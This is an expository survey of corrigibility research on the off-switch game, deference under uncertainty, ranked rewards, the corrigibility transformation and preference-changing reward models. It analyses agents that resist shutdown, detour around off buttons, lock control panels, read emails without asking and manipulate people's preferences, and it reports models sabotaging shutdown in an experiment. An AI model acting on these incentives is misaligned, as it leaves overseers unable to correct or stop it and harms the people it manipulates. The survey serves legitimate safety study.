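Neth adapts an example of Russell's to show what happens without perfect access. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer has a chance ε of misrepresenting her preferences, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε is above about 1.2%. This limit is low because wrongly rejecting a good hotel gives up 45 on average, while booking a bad one loses only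 5. In the desk example, the limit was 9.5% even at p = 0.95, because shredding papers the owner wants loses twice as much as leaving unwanted ones.

Alice might mislead Rob because the line is noisy, she has a strategic reason to, or she is deceiving herself. Neth points out that Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, since it can listen and then book the hotel anyway. Deferring to Alice also takes away the option of ignoring her answer, so the theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't imply that an agent will defer.

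Whether the robot defers therefore depends heavily on its starting belief. With an owner who is wrong 5% of the time, a desk robot at p = 0.7 defers and one at p = 0.99 doesn't. If deference requires a good starting belief about what people want, designers who can't write down a reliable reward function face much the same problem. This seems to me the most damaging of Neth's points, since it applies even to a robot that reasons perfectly.

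The assumption of expected utility matters because other decision rules can make an agent avoid information. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the desk robot uses this rule at p = 0.5, and its owner's answers are right 85% of the time. If it asks and does as it is told, it has a 42.5% chance of gaining 10, a 7.5% chance of losing 20 and an even chance of 0. The rule values this at

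−20 + 0.925² × 20 + 0.425² × 10 ≈ −1.1

Leaving the papers without asking is worth 0, so the robot doesn't ask, although an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value the answer at 2.75. The robot can't solve this by hearing the answer and staying cautious, because after hearing "discard" it would judge shredding worthwhile. The result in this example is only an untidy desk, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to defer. Neth notes that people are often cautious in this way and may want machines to be as well.

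The assumption that the agent updates by Bayes' rule fails for more practical reasons. Exact updating is too slow for large problems, and any physical system can malfunction. An agent that sees some chance of reacting wrongly to evidence will sometimes do best not to observe it, even when observing it takes no time or resources.

Neth considers the objection that such failures might be very rare, but sees no good reason to expect this, because misleading statements about preferences are common. Even a rare failure could be irreversible. More generally, it is hard to prove that an AI system will be beneficial, because the strong assumptions needed for useful theorems may not hold for real systems, and weaker assumptions that apply widely prove little.

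### People who can't compare two options

Benavoli and colleagues keep the basic structure of the off-switch game but model how the robot learns. The person first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses them to estimate the person's utility function, and then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. The person cannot always tell apart options of similar value, so choices between them are partly random.

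If the person is rational, the result matches the original one. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain robot defers only if it is uncertain enough. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution deferred in some cases, even when they only approximated the distribution.

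Their new result concerns incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. Suppose the desk's owner cares about tidiness and keeping records, but has no settled way to trade one against the other. Shredding is worth +10 for tidiness and −20 for records. If the robot demands a yes or no, the owner has to improvise a weighting, and will say yes only when tidiness gets more than two thirds of the weight. If the weight on tidiness varies around two thirds from day to day, the owner will say yes on some days and no on others.

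Benavoli and colleagues prove that when an owner is forced to choose between options they can't compare, a robot that assumes a single utility function will interpret the choice as irrational. The robot infers a high error rate even though the owner has made no mistake, so it has less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies often train language models on the same kind of forced choice, by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

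The remedy is to let people say when their values conflict and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. One option then beats another only if it is better by the person's own standards, without inventing a way to trade those standards off against each other. Under this rule, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting alone or doing nothing. This restores the original guarantee for people with conflicting values, but for people who make real mistakes, the result still depends on the case.

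Some critics, including Neth, object that an agent may lack the information to form precise probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that critics often confuse imprecise learning with imprecise preferences. A robot can use ordinary probabilities to learn about a person whose preferences are incomplete.

### Putting obedience first

Another response is to reward deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi, whose theorem ruled out a single reward function for corrigibility, proposes five separate reward functions for a version of Garber and colleagues' game. In order of priority, they reward the assistant for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task reward has a fixed limit, and the weight on waiting is large enough that no combination of the other four can outweigh it. The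 assistant therefore waits regardless of how confident it is, how information is divided between it and the human, or how often the human errs.

This guarantees obedience but not good results, and Nayebi proves that neither implies the other. In the desk example, with p = 0.5 and an owner who is wrong 40% of the time, a robot that always defers earns −1 on average, while one that left the papers alone would earn 0. At p = 0.99, a robot that shreds without asking earns 9.7 on average but gives its owner no chance to stop it. Nayebi shows that the obedient assistant does no harm on average if the human stops it whenever the available evidence favors stopping, and if switching it off is harmless on average.

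Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design by asking how large a reward for obeying a shutdown instruction would have to be. If the reward is 100 and shredding a pile of papers is worth 10, a robot with eleven piles left gains by ignoring the instruction. Any finite reward fails once there is enough work to do. They therefore rank outcomes lexicographically, so the robot first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. The robot must also value shutdown only when someone has asked for it, or it would have a reason to switch itself off.

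In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is supposed to take priority.

Absolute priorities cause trouble when a rule is vague or its consequences are uncertain. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid this problem, provided something else can take over safely, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. They also assume that people make no mistakes about whether they want the robot to shut down. That assumption fails for the toddler in the driverless car, since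 a car built this way would stop whenever the toddler pressed the button. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe for this kind of reason. They add that machines will sometimes be wrong to refuse, and that operators should then be able to overrule them.

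## When uncertainty runs out or the model is wrong, 2017 onwards

Under the off-switch theorem, a robot has a reason to defer to its owner because the owner knows something the robot doesn't. The robot loses that reason if it can find out the same thing by itself, and it can lose it if its list of possible preferences leaves out the one its owner has. Critics raised both problems from 2017 onwards, and later researchers designed agents that accept correction for reasons other than uncertainty.

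### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the standard statement of the first problem. Its example is an AI system that considers three utility functions equally likely, with no outcome nearly ideal under all three. The system also believes that people know which function is right and would do fairly well by it if they switched the system off and did the work themselves.

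The system starts to favour the first function and acts on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose that pursuing the right function would score 100, pursuing the wrong one would score 0, and a compromise would score 40 under either. Suppose also that people would score 60 if the system shut down. Guessing would score 50 on average, so the system does best by shutting down, even though people are much less effective than it is.

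But the system has another option. It could avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then score nearly 100. The argument that it will do so has four premises:

1. People's behaviour contains evidence about θ that the agent can collect while it keeps running.
2. Once it has that evidence, the agent expects to do better by acting on it alone than by leaving the decision to people.
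3. Shutdown would take away that opportunity.
4. The agent can foresee all this before it has collected the evidence.

If all four are true, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. A Bayesian agent can predict that it will act on whatever it learns, even though it can't predict which way the evidence will move its belief.

Arbital explains why designers can't block the first premise by making the agent believe that it can't identify the right function by watching people. The agent was willing to shut down only because it expected people to act differently depending on which function was right, so their behaviour is evidence of which one is right. If people would do the same thing under every function, and that action scored well under all of them, the agent could probably find something that scored even better. If the right function were unrelated to what people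 do, the agent would have no reason to defer to them. It would learn what it could and then maximise the mean reward.

### Learning instead of deferring

Suppose the desk robot has p = 0.7 and its owner gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If the robot proposes to shred the papers and lets the owner decide, the expected value is 4.4. The robot can also learn for certain whether the owner wants the papers by reading the owner's old emails, which carries a penalty of 1. If it reads the emails and then acts without asking, it earns 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 7 − 1 = 6.

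A robot that has read the emails does worse by giving its owner a veto, because the owner would wrongly stop it one time in five. Reading the emails and then deferring is worth only 4.6. If the owner were perfectly reliable, deferring without reading them would be worth 7, and the robot would have no reason to open them. Reading them becomes the better plan once the owner's error rate is above 1 in 13, or about 8%.

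Access to the emails also changes how the robot responds to the off switch before it has read them. If the owner reaches for the switch, p falls to about 0.37. Shredding the papers would now lose about 9 on average, so a robot without access to the emails would let the owner switch it off. But reading the emails and then acting is still worth about 2.7, while shutdown is worth 0, so a robot that can read them has a reason to keep the owner away from the switch.

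### Whether the agent ends up right

One reply is that an agent that has learned the right preferences doesn't need to defer. The desk robot's owner gets 6 on average from the robot that reads the emails and 4.4 from the one that defers, so the veto only does harm. If the owner's true preferences are on the robot's list and it learns correctly, the robot is right that shutdown would be a mistake.

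The reply is that this requires a learning procedure that reaches the right answer once it has seen all the evidence, and nobody knows how to write one. Many researchers wanted corrigibility as a safeguard in case the procedure was wrong. The agent's uncertainty protects people while it still has something to learn, but not if its procedure learns the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The article describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI asks what the colour is, is told "red", kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Russell objects that this AI must have started out giving zero probability to people wanting anything other than paperclips in one of three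 colours. In his view, the example only restates the point that an AI with a fixed objective won't want anyone to switch it off.

Russell adds that a list without the truth may still contain something very close to it. If people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky answers that any rule people can currently write down would settle on an average far from human values, and that maximising this average would destroy everything people care about. He also points out that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. An agent with a perfect rule would do what people wanted but still wouldn't let them edit the rule, and if the designers had left out one line of code, they couldn't add it later.

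Russell's remaining argument is that staying on to observe people is itself an action. If an agent isn't sure people would allow this, perhaps because the agent is blocking a railway line, it should propose staying on and wait for an answer. This works with a rational owner. But if the desk robot's owner wrongly refuses requests to read the emails 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, so the robot reads them without asking.

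Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Suppose the owner's emails mislead the desk robot because they were about a different pile. If the robot treats them as proof, p rises to 1 and nothing the owner says can lower it. If the robot leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner wants the papers, five independent objections from an owner who is right 80% of the time will bring p below 2/3, and the robot will leave the papers alone. But the robot won't choose to wait for five objections, because the first one wouldn't change its decision.

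Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty can't correct an error that the agent's model rules out. Russell's 99.9% is possible, but it is a hoped-for result, not a method of reaching it. Uncertainty may still be a useful stopgap, since an agent with a lot left to learn will ask about many things it would otherwise get wrong.

An Arbital article suggests that a full solution might need an agent that expects its reasoning about the right function to go wrong, however it uses the evidence, unless it shuts down. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that one of two cities will kill them, and that whichever they choose will be the wrong one. An ordinary Bayesian agent instead updates its belief when it learns that it has made a mistake, and trusts the new conclusion.

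### Robots with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used a series of small games to show what can happen when a robot's model is wrong. In each game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human gives orders, which the robot treats as evidence about θ. But one time in ten, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so it values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that its reward function might be wrong.

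A faulty robot values the risky route at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that route whatever it believes about θ, and no order can change its choice. The human therefore loses 50 in one game out of twenty, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the human can never earn more than 2 in a game, the average is negative however well the human plays. The later games add a shutdown button partway along the risky route.

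| What the game changes | What a faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky route | No |
| A button, which the robot may ignore | Ignores it | No |
| The robot's code forces it to obey the button | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, with a detour around the button | Takes the detour | No |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutdown | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No |
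| Shutdown pays what the robot expected from continuing, and the detour loses 0.01 | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but the detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | No |

When the code forces obedience, the human can always order the safe route and press the button if the robot goes the wrong way. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. This strategy fails when the robot can take the detour, because a faulty robot accounts for the chance that a person will press the button by mistake and avoids the place where the button works. The last two games use a simple version of the compensation in indifference methods, and the result depends on a hundredth of a point. Carey thinks a small gain from the detour is as realistic as a small loss, since a robot might find another use for the button's parts.

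The theorems about deference and obedience don't apply here, because they assume that the robot's belief about θ is correct given its evidence. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot checks whether people's orders fit its model, would catch some errors but not all. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It would predict every order correctly during the trial and then carry out the bad action forever, so it would never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

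Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail like this. A designer who thought of sign errors could also add them to the robot's list of possibilities, and an order to stop would then be evidence of a sign error. But the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter for this approach to make it safe, and Carey argues that the calculations would be intractable. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The robot must also have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. The games show that this last requirement is hard to meet with a few adjustments to the reward.

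### More than one decision

A robot with a correct model can also refuse to shut down if it has more than one decision to make. In the original off-switch game, the robot gives up only one action by switching off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action would do harm, but the second might be useful and 99 rounds remain. So instead of shutting down, it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next.

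The essay fixes this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". A rational human who thinks the second action is worth trying will say "wait", so "shut down" then means that nothing the robot could do is worthwhile, and the robot obeys. The fix fails if the human makes mistakes, and people probably make more mistakes when judging a plan with many steps. The robot could ask about one small action at a time, but then it would have to interrupt people before, for example, picking up each mug.

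A commenter doubts that it is safe to judge small actions separately, because someone who had to approve each bit that an AI sent over the internet would have no idea what they were approving. The commenter also thinks human irrationality matters less than a wrong model of it, because a robot with a perfectly accurate model of how people are irrational can still learn from them.

According to the essay, the way these robots fail is somewhat reassuring. They ignore the instruction to shut down, but they pause or look for something else to do, and are unlikely to go ahead with the action that prompted the instruction. This applies to robots with the right reward function, whereas Carey's faulty robot ignores the instruction and carries on, for a loss of 50.

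### Ranked rewards and their limits

Nayebi abandons the attempt to derive obedience from uncertainty. His proof that no single reward function can be fully corrigible starts with an agent that maximises expected reward over its beliefs. Shutdown is worth 0 whatever the agent believes, so it refuses to shut down whenever its beliefs make continuing worth more than 0.

This is compatible with the off-switch theorem, because an instruction to shut down can lower the expected value of every way of continuing below 0, but it doesn't for a desk robot that can still read its owner's emails.

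If the agent can overwrite its own rewards with a high constant, it will do so whatever it believes about human preferences, so learning more about people won't prevent this.

Nayebi's alternative, the five ranked reward functions, depends on the gaps between their weights. Suppose the task reward is always between −20 and 20, and the smallest possible penalty for a side effect is 0.5. Weights of 143 for waiting, 83 for keeping the switch working, 82 for honesty, 81 for low impact and 1 for the task then meet his conditions. Waiting for approval scores +143 and acting without it scores −143, a difference of 286. The assistant could gain at most 285 elsewhere by not waiting (164 from honesty, 81 from low impact and 40 from the task), so it always waits. If the smallest penalty were 0.01, the weight on low impact would have to be more than 4,000, and the weights above it would have to be larger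 still.

He proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent using two cases. In the first, an assistant is obedient, but its human approves a harmful action every time. In the second, an assistant disables its off switch to do something that always helps a little.

The guarantee is much weaker for a series of decisions. Nayebi has to show that the advantage of waiting now is greater than anything the assistant might gain later by not waiting. He notes that if the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more, a larger weight on waiting can't achieve this, because it also increases the rewards at stake later. He suggests limiting the size of rewards instead. But because the weights are in descending order, the conditions in his theorem can all hold only if γ is below 1/9, and an agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead.

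An attacker could also overwrite the five functions. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof describes an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program stops running, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible. Nayebi describes the framework as a guide to what designers should measure, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

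### The corrigibility transformation

Nayebi's assistant is obedient, but it must wait for approval before every action. Hudson proposes a way to make an agent accept updates to its goal without needing to ask for approval or be uncertain about anything. The method starts from any goal and builds a corrigible version of it in three steps.

First, the designer sets γ to 0, so the agent cares only about its immediate reward, and makes that reward equal to the long-term value of the action under the original goal. The agent now behaves as before, including any resistance to updates. Second, the designer gives the agent a free way to reject updates, by attaching a choice between "accept" and "reject" to every action. An agent that can reject updates for nothing has no reason to pay for a lock. Third, the designer scores every action as if the agent had chosen "reject", and adds a small bonus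 δ for choosing "accept":

R_C(s, a, choice) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the choice is "accept"

Here Q is the expected long-term value under the original goal.

Take the desk robot with a fixed rule in favour of shredding, which locked its control panel to stop its owner installing a new rule. With δ = 0.1 and no discounting, the scores are:

| What the robot does | Original rule | Transformed rule |
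|---|---|---|
| Warms up the shredder and rejects the update | 10 | 10 |
| Warms up the shredder and accepts the update | 0 | 10.1 |
| Locks the panel and chooses "reject" | 8 | 8 |
| Locks the panel and chooses "accept" | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the transformed rule, the robot warms up the shredder, leaves the panel alone and accepts the update. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. In practice, the agent would have to estimate Q, but its incentive to accept doesn't depend on the estimate's accuracy, because the same estimate appears in the scores for accepting and rejecting. The designer can also give the reward after the robot chooses an action but before it acts, so the robot gains nothing by tampering with its goal or beliefs.

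The proof assumes that the agent's original goal doesn't include preserving that goal for its own sake. The performance guarantee also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. A drawback of the method is that designers have to build a working way for the agent to refuse updates, then rely on the bonus to stop the agent from using it.

The method also has trouble with Carey's last game. Suppose the desk robot could gain 0.01 by using wires from its control panel to improve the shredder. The transformed rule would also reward taking the wires, after which the owner could no longer install anything. The robot would still be corrigible under Hudson's definition, because it would take the wires even if its goal were certain to persist. Hudson warns designers to always penalize disruption of the update channel.

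An agent might also build other agents that don't accept updates. Hudson extends the method by penalising any action that creates such an agent, and by letting each agent reject updates to the agents it creates. This requires a list of all the actions that could create an incorrigible agent, and nobody has such a list for real systems.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal past legitimate and illegitimate tiles that could shut it down, and it was supposed to disable only the illegitimate ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents with ordinary rewards, bonuses for being updated or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large bonus for being updated worked fairly well, but the agent often ignored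 ripe fruit next to it and went looking for an update. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour.

A transformed desk robot still shreds papers its owner wants to keep if the owner doesn't send the update in time. It has no reason to ask first, because its goal includes no uncertainty about whether the owner wants them. People also have to know what the new goal should be, which Hudson acknowledges may be impossible for tasks beyond human understanding.

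### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) look for a compromise between asking about everything and asking about nothing. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether to "play" (let the agent act) or "ask". At the same moment, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The agent's action goes ahead unless the layer asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the agent down.

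Overman and Bayati's main theorem covers Markov potential games, in which a single shared function changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. The human's value is the shared function plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's policy. They assume that this remainder doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the switch raises the AI's value, it raises the shared function by the same amount and therefore can't lower the human's value.

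Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to meet these conditions, and it makes the theorem almost trivial, because whatever helps one player helps the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They show that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight by changing policy alone without making the pair unsafe. If each of the human's corrections loses at most ε of the task's long-term value, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ).

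These results depend on the designers knowing which actions are unsafe in each state. If the two players' rewards each differ from a common reward by up to κ, a change in play that benefits the AI can reduce the human's value by up to 4κ / (1 − γ). In Carey's games, the true and faulty rewards for the risky route are −50 and 54 when θ is 1, so κ is 52, half the difference between them. With γ = 0.9, the limit on the human's loss is 2,080, which is too high to protect the human.

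Overman and Bayati tested a trained agent on a grid after adding lava to its usual route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Early in the practice that followed, about 15% of steps or routes, depending on the count used, were unsafe. That rate fell to zero within 2,500 rounds.

 The two players started by asking and overseeing about half the time, and ended at 28%, mostly near the lava.

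Overman and Bayati also tried the method on 144 tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email, smart locks and payment services. Many instructions left out something important. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. The assistant learned to ask at risky points like this and made fewer unsafe choices. A second language model played the human, so the test doesn't show how well real people would learn their part.

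The drawback of this design is that the human can't stop an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to study what would lead an agent to ask when nobody can force it to. If the layer wrongly learns that a dangerous step is safe, the agent takes it, even if the human is watching and objects.

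## Actions that change the preferences themselves, 2024 onwards

The desk robot's owner may want old papers kept this year and discarded next year. If θ can change, a belief based on old evidence goes out of date. If the robot's actions affect θ, changing what the owner wants may also be easier than providing it.

### Tracking a preference that moves

Suppose a new pile of papers arrives every morning, and each night there is a 10% chance that the owner switches between wanting them discarded and wanting them kept. If the owner truthfully answers "discard" on Monday, p rises to 1, but it falls to 0.9 by Tuesday and to about 0.55 after ten days without another answer. At p = 0.9, asking is worth 8 and shredding immediately is worth 7, so the robot asks again on Tuesday.

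A robot that expects its owner's preferences to change is easier to correct. Suppose the owner's answers are right 80% of the time, and the robot hears "discard" ten days in a row and then "keep". A robot that started at p = 0.5 and assumes θ is fixed still puts the odds on "discard" at about 262,000 to 1, so it shreds the papers. A robot that allows for a 10% chance of θ changing each night lowers its probability of "discard" to about 0.63, below the 2/3 threshold for shredding, and leaves the papers alone. Older answers become less informative about the current θ, so this robot always has more to learn from its owner. This makes the problem of fully updated deference less severe, at least for a robot that cannot influence θ.

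*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that guides a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. The robot steers towards junctions where the person's choice of direction will help reveal their destination, and it revises its belief and its route when it infers that the person has switched destinations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning guarantees only for changes in θ that are fixed before the game starts. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if θ can change in response to earlier rounds.

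### Dynamic-reward MDPs

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), a model in which the agent's actions can change θ, the person's "cognitive state". This state includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. A DR-MDP has states, actions, a set of possible values of θ, and a reward function R_θ for each value. Its transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ.

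In the pair (s, θ), θ is the owner's actual preference, whereas b in the augmented state (s, b) is the robot's belief about that preference. When the desk robot asks a question and p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, b changes but θ stays the same. If the owner's preference moves from "keep" to "discard", θ changes even if the robot doesn't notice. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows θ, so their model doesn't need b.

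A model with both features keeps (s, b) as its state and lets b describe a θ that moves. The robot first works out how θ may have changed, then applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ′) ∝ P(o | s′, θ′, a) Σ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) b(θ)

The sum runs over the old values of θ, and ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. If θ were fixed, the robot could never expect its belief to move in a particular direction, but here it can, because its action may change θ. This robot can have a reason to manipulate its owner even if it reasons perfectly, whereas a riggable learning process has a faulty rule for learning.

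Suppose that at p = 0.5 the desk robot can persuade its owner to run a paperless office. Persuasion always works and carries a penalty of 2. Persuading the owner and then shredding is worth 10 − 2 = 8, while asking and doing as told is worth 4, so the robot persuades. Judged by what the owner wanted before being persuaded, the same plan is worth −5 − 2 = −7.

The Bellman equation gives 8 because the belief-weighted reward scores each action by the owner's preferences at the time of that action. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is only one choice, and that adding θ to the state doesn't justify it. To use the original preferences instead, the robot would need a joint belief about what the owner originally wanted and what the owner wants now. Carroll and colleagues also prove that any rule for scoring complete histories turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP if the state includes the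 whole history, but the designer still has to choose the rule.

### Eight objectives for one person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. The ordinary Bob gives 10 to each step at which the system does nothing and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −100 and 100. These are the totals over three steps, starting with the ordinary Bob:

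| Objective | Preferences that count | Do nothing | Influence at every step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Influence |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, with no influence allowed | 30 | Not allowed | Do nothing |
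| Myopic | Bob's now, for one step only | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Those a designer selects, here the ordinary Bob's | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Both Bobs', neither of whom may do worse than under inaction | Allowed | Not allowed | Do nothing |

The two objectives that convert Bob resemble ones already in use. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time maximises something like real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is closer to maximising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is one reason chatbots flatter people.

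Planning further ahead can create an incentive to influence preferences. Over two steps, real-time reward gives 20 for doing nothing and 0 for influence, so the system leaves Bob alone. It influences him only if it plans for three or more steps. For a simple class of models with two reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove that an agent that plans far enough ahead will permanently change preferences if doing so raises the long-run average reward. Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem, because a recommender that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may predict that clickbait drives users away.

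Most of the objectives that protect Bob fail in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, an AI that maximises his initial reward keeps him one, and pulls him back if he happens to recover. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him to become one, and he then rates every step −10. An agent that judges outcomes by fixed preferences can therefore still change the person who holds them.

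### Influence that seems welcome

Carroll and colleagues' second story uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, but any rule that depends only on the states, transitions and rewards must treat them the same.

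Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that designers could collect every such fact for a system that talks to people about everything. Their doubt seems right for a general chatbot, though the designer of an exercise app could ask customers in advance whether they want to be pushed.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious rule. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It then rules out any allowed policy if another allowed policy scores higher under some of these functions and no lower under the rest. Unlike real-time reward, it doesn't require comparing scores from the reward functions a person has at different times, but it forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

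ParetoUD can also approve influence that looks bad. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units a day, so he drinks one, and he rates this outcome −1. An AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. His original self rates the result 0, but the anxious Charlie rates it −5. ParetoUD still picks this plan, because the anxious Charlie would have rated drinking one unit no better.

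Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that systems people use every day will influence them anyway. They extend the DR-MDP in three ways. First, they divide θ into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. Second, they add the person's beliefs about the world to the state, and the AI can observe neither these beliefs nor θ directly. Third, they separate designers' choices about how the system presents information from the AI's actions, so that an influence can be traced to its source.

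The AI in this model maximises its estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. One limit caps the total conflict between layers, for example when longer hours to support a family damage family life. Another caps how much the person would regret, at the end, what happened. On its own, the regret limit has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob would regret nothing once converted. Protection therefore has to come from the other limits, and somebody has to decide how strict they should be.

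### Weighting present and future selves

Philosophers have studied this problem in choices such as becoming a parent or changing career, which affect what one will value. Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In Bob's case, if each of the three steps counts as one self with equal weight, converting him scores (−300 + 300 + 300) / 3 = 100, against 30 for doing nothing, so the system would convert him. Pettigrew's remedy is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. The system leaves Bob alone once the ordinary Bob has more than 45% of the weight, but the same weights would stop it from nudging Diana.

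The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the idea to the AI's own goals instead of a person's. In the example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it, and will make 500 more if nobody intervenes. Its makers want it to make 500 staples instead, under a new utility function that values each staple at 10. An ordinary agent uses its present utility function to value continuing at 1,000 and switching at 500, so it refuses. An agent that averages its present and future utilities values switching at (500 + 5,000) / 2 = 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so it accepts.

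This agent doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences, so it lacks the usual reason to avoid shutdown while it studies people. But it accepts the new goal only because that goal gives such a high reward. If each staple were worth 1, switching would score 500 and the agent would refuse, so the makers have to set the value of each staple above 3. For the same reason, the agent would like to rewrite its own goal to one that gives more reward, or to manipulate people into rewriting it.

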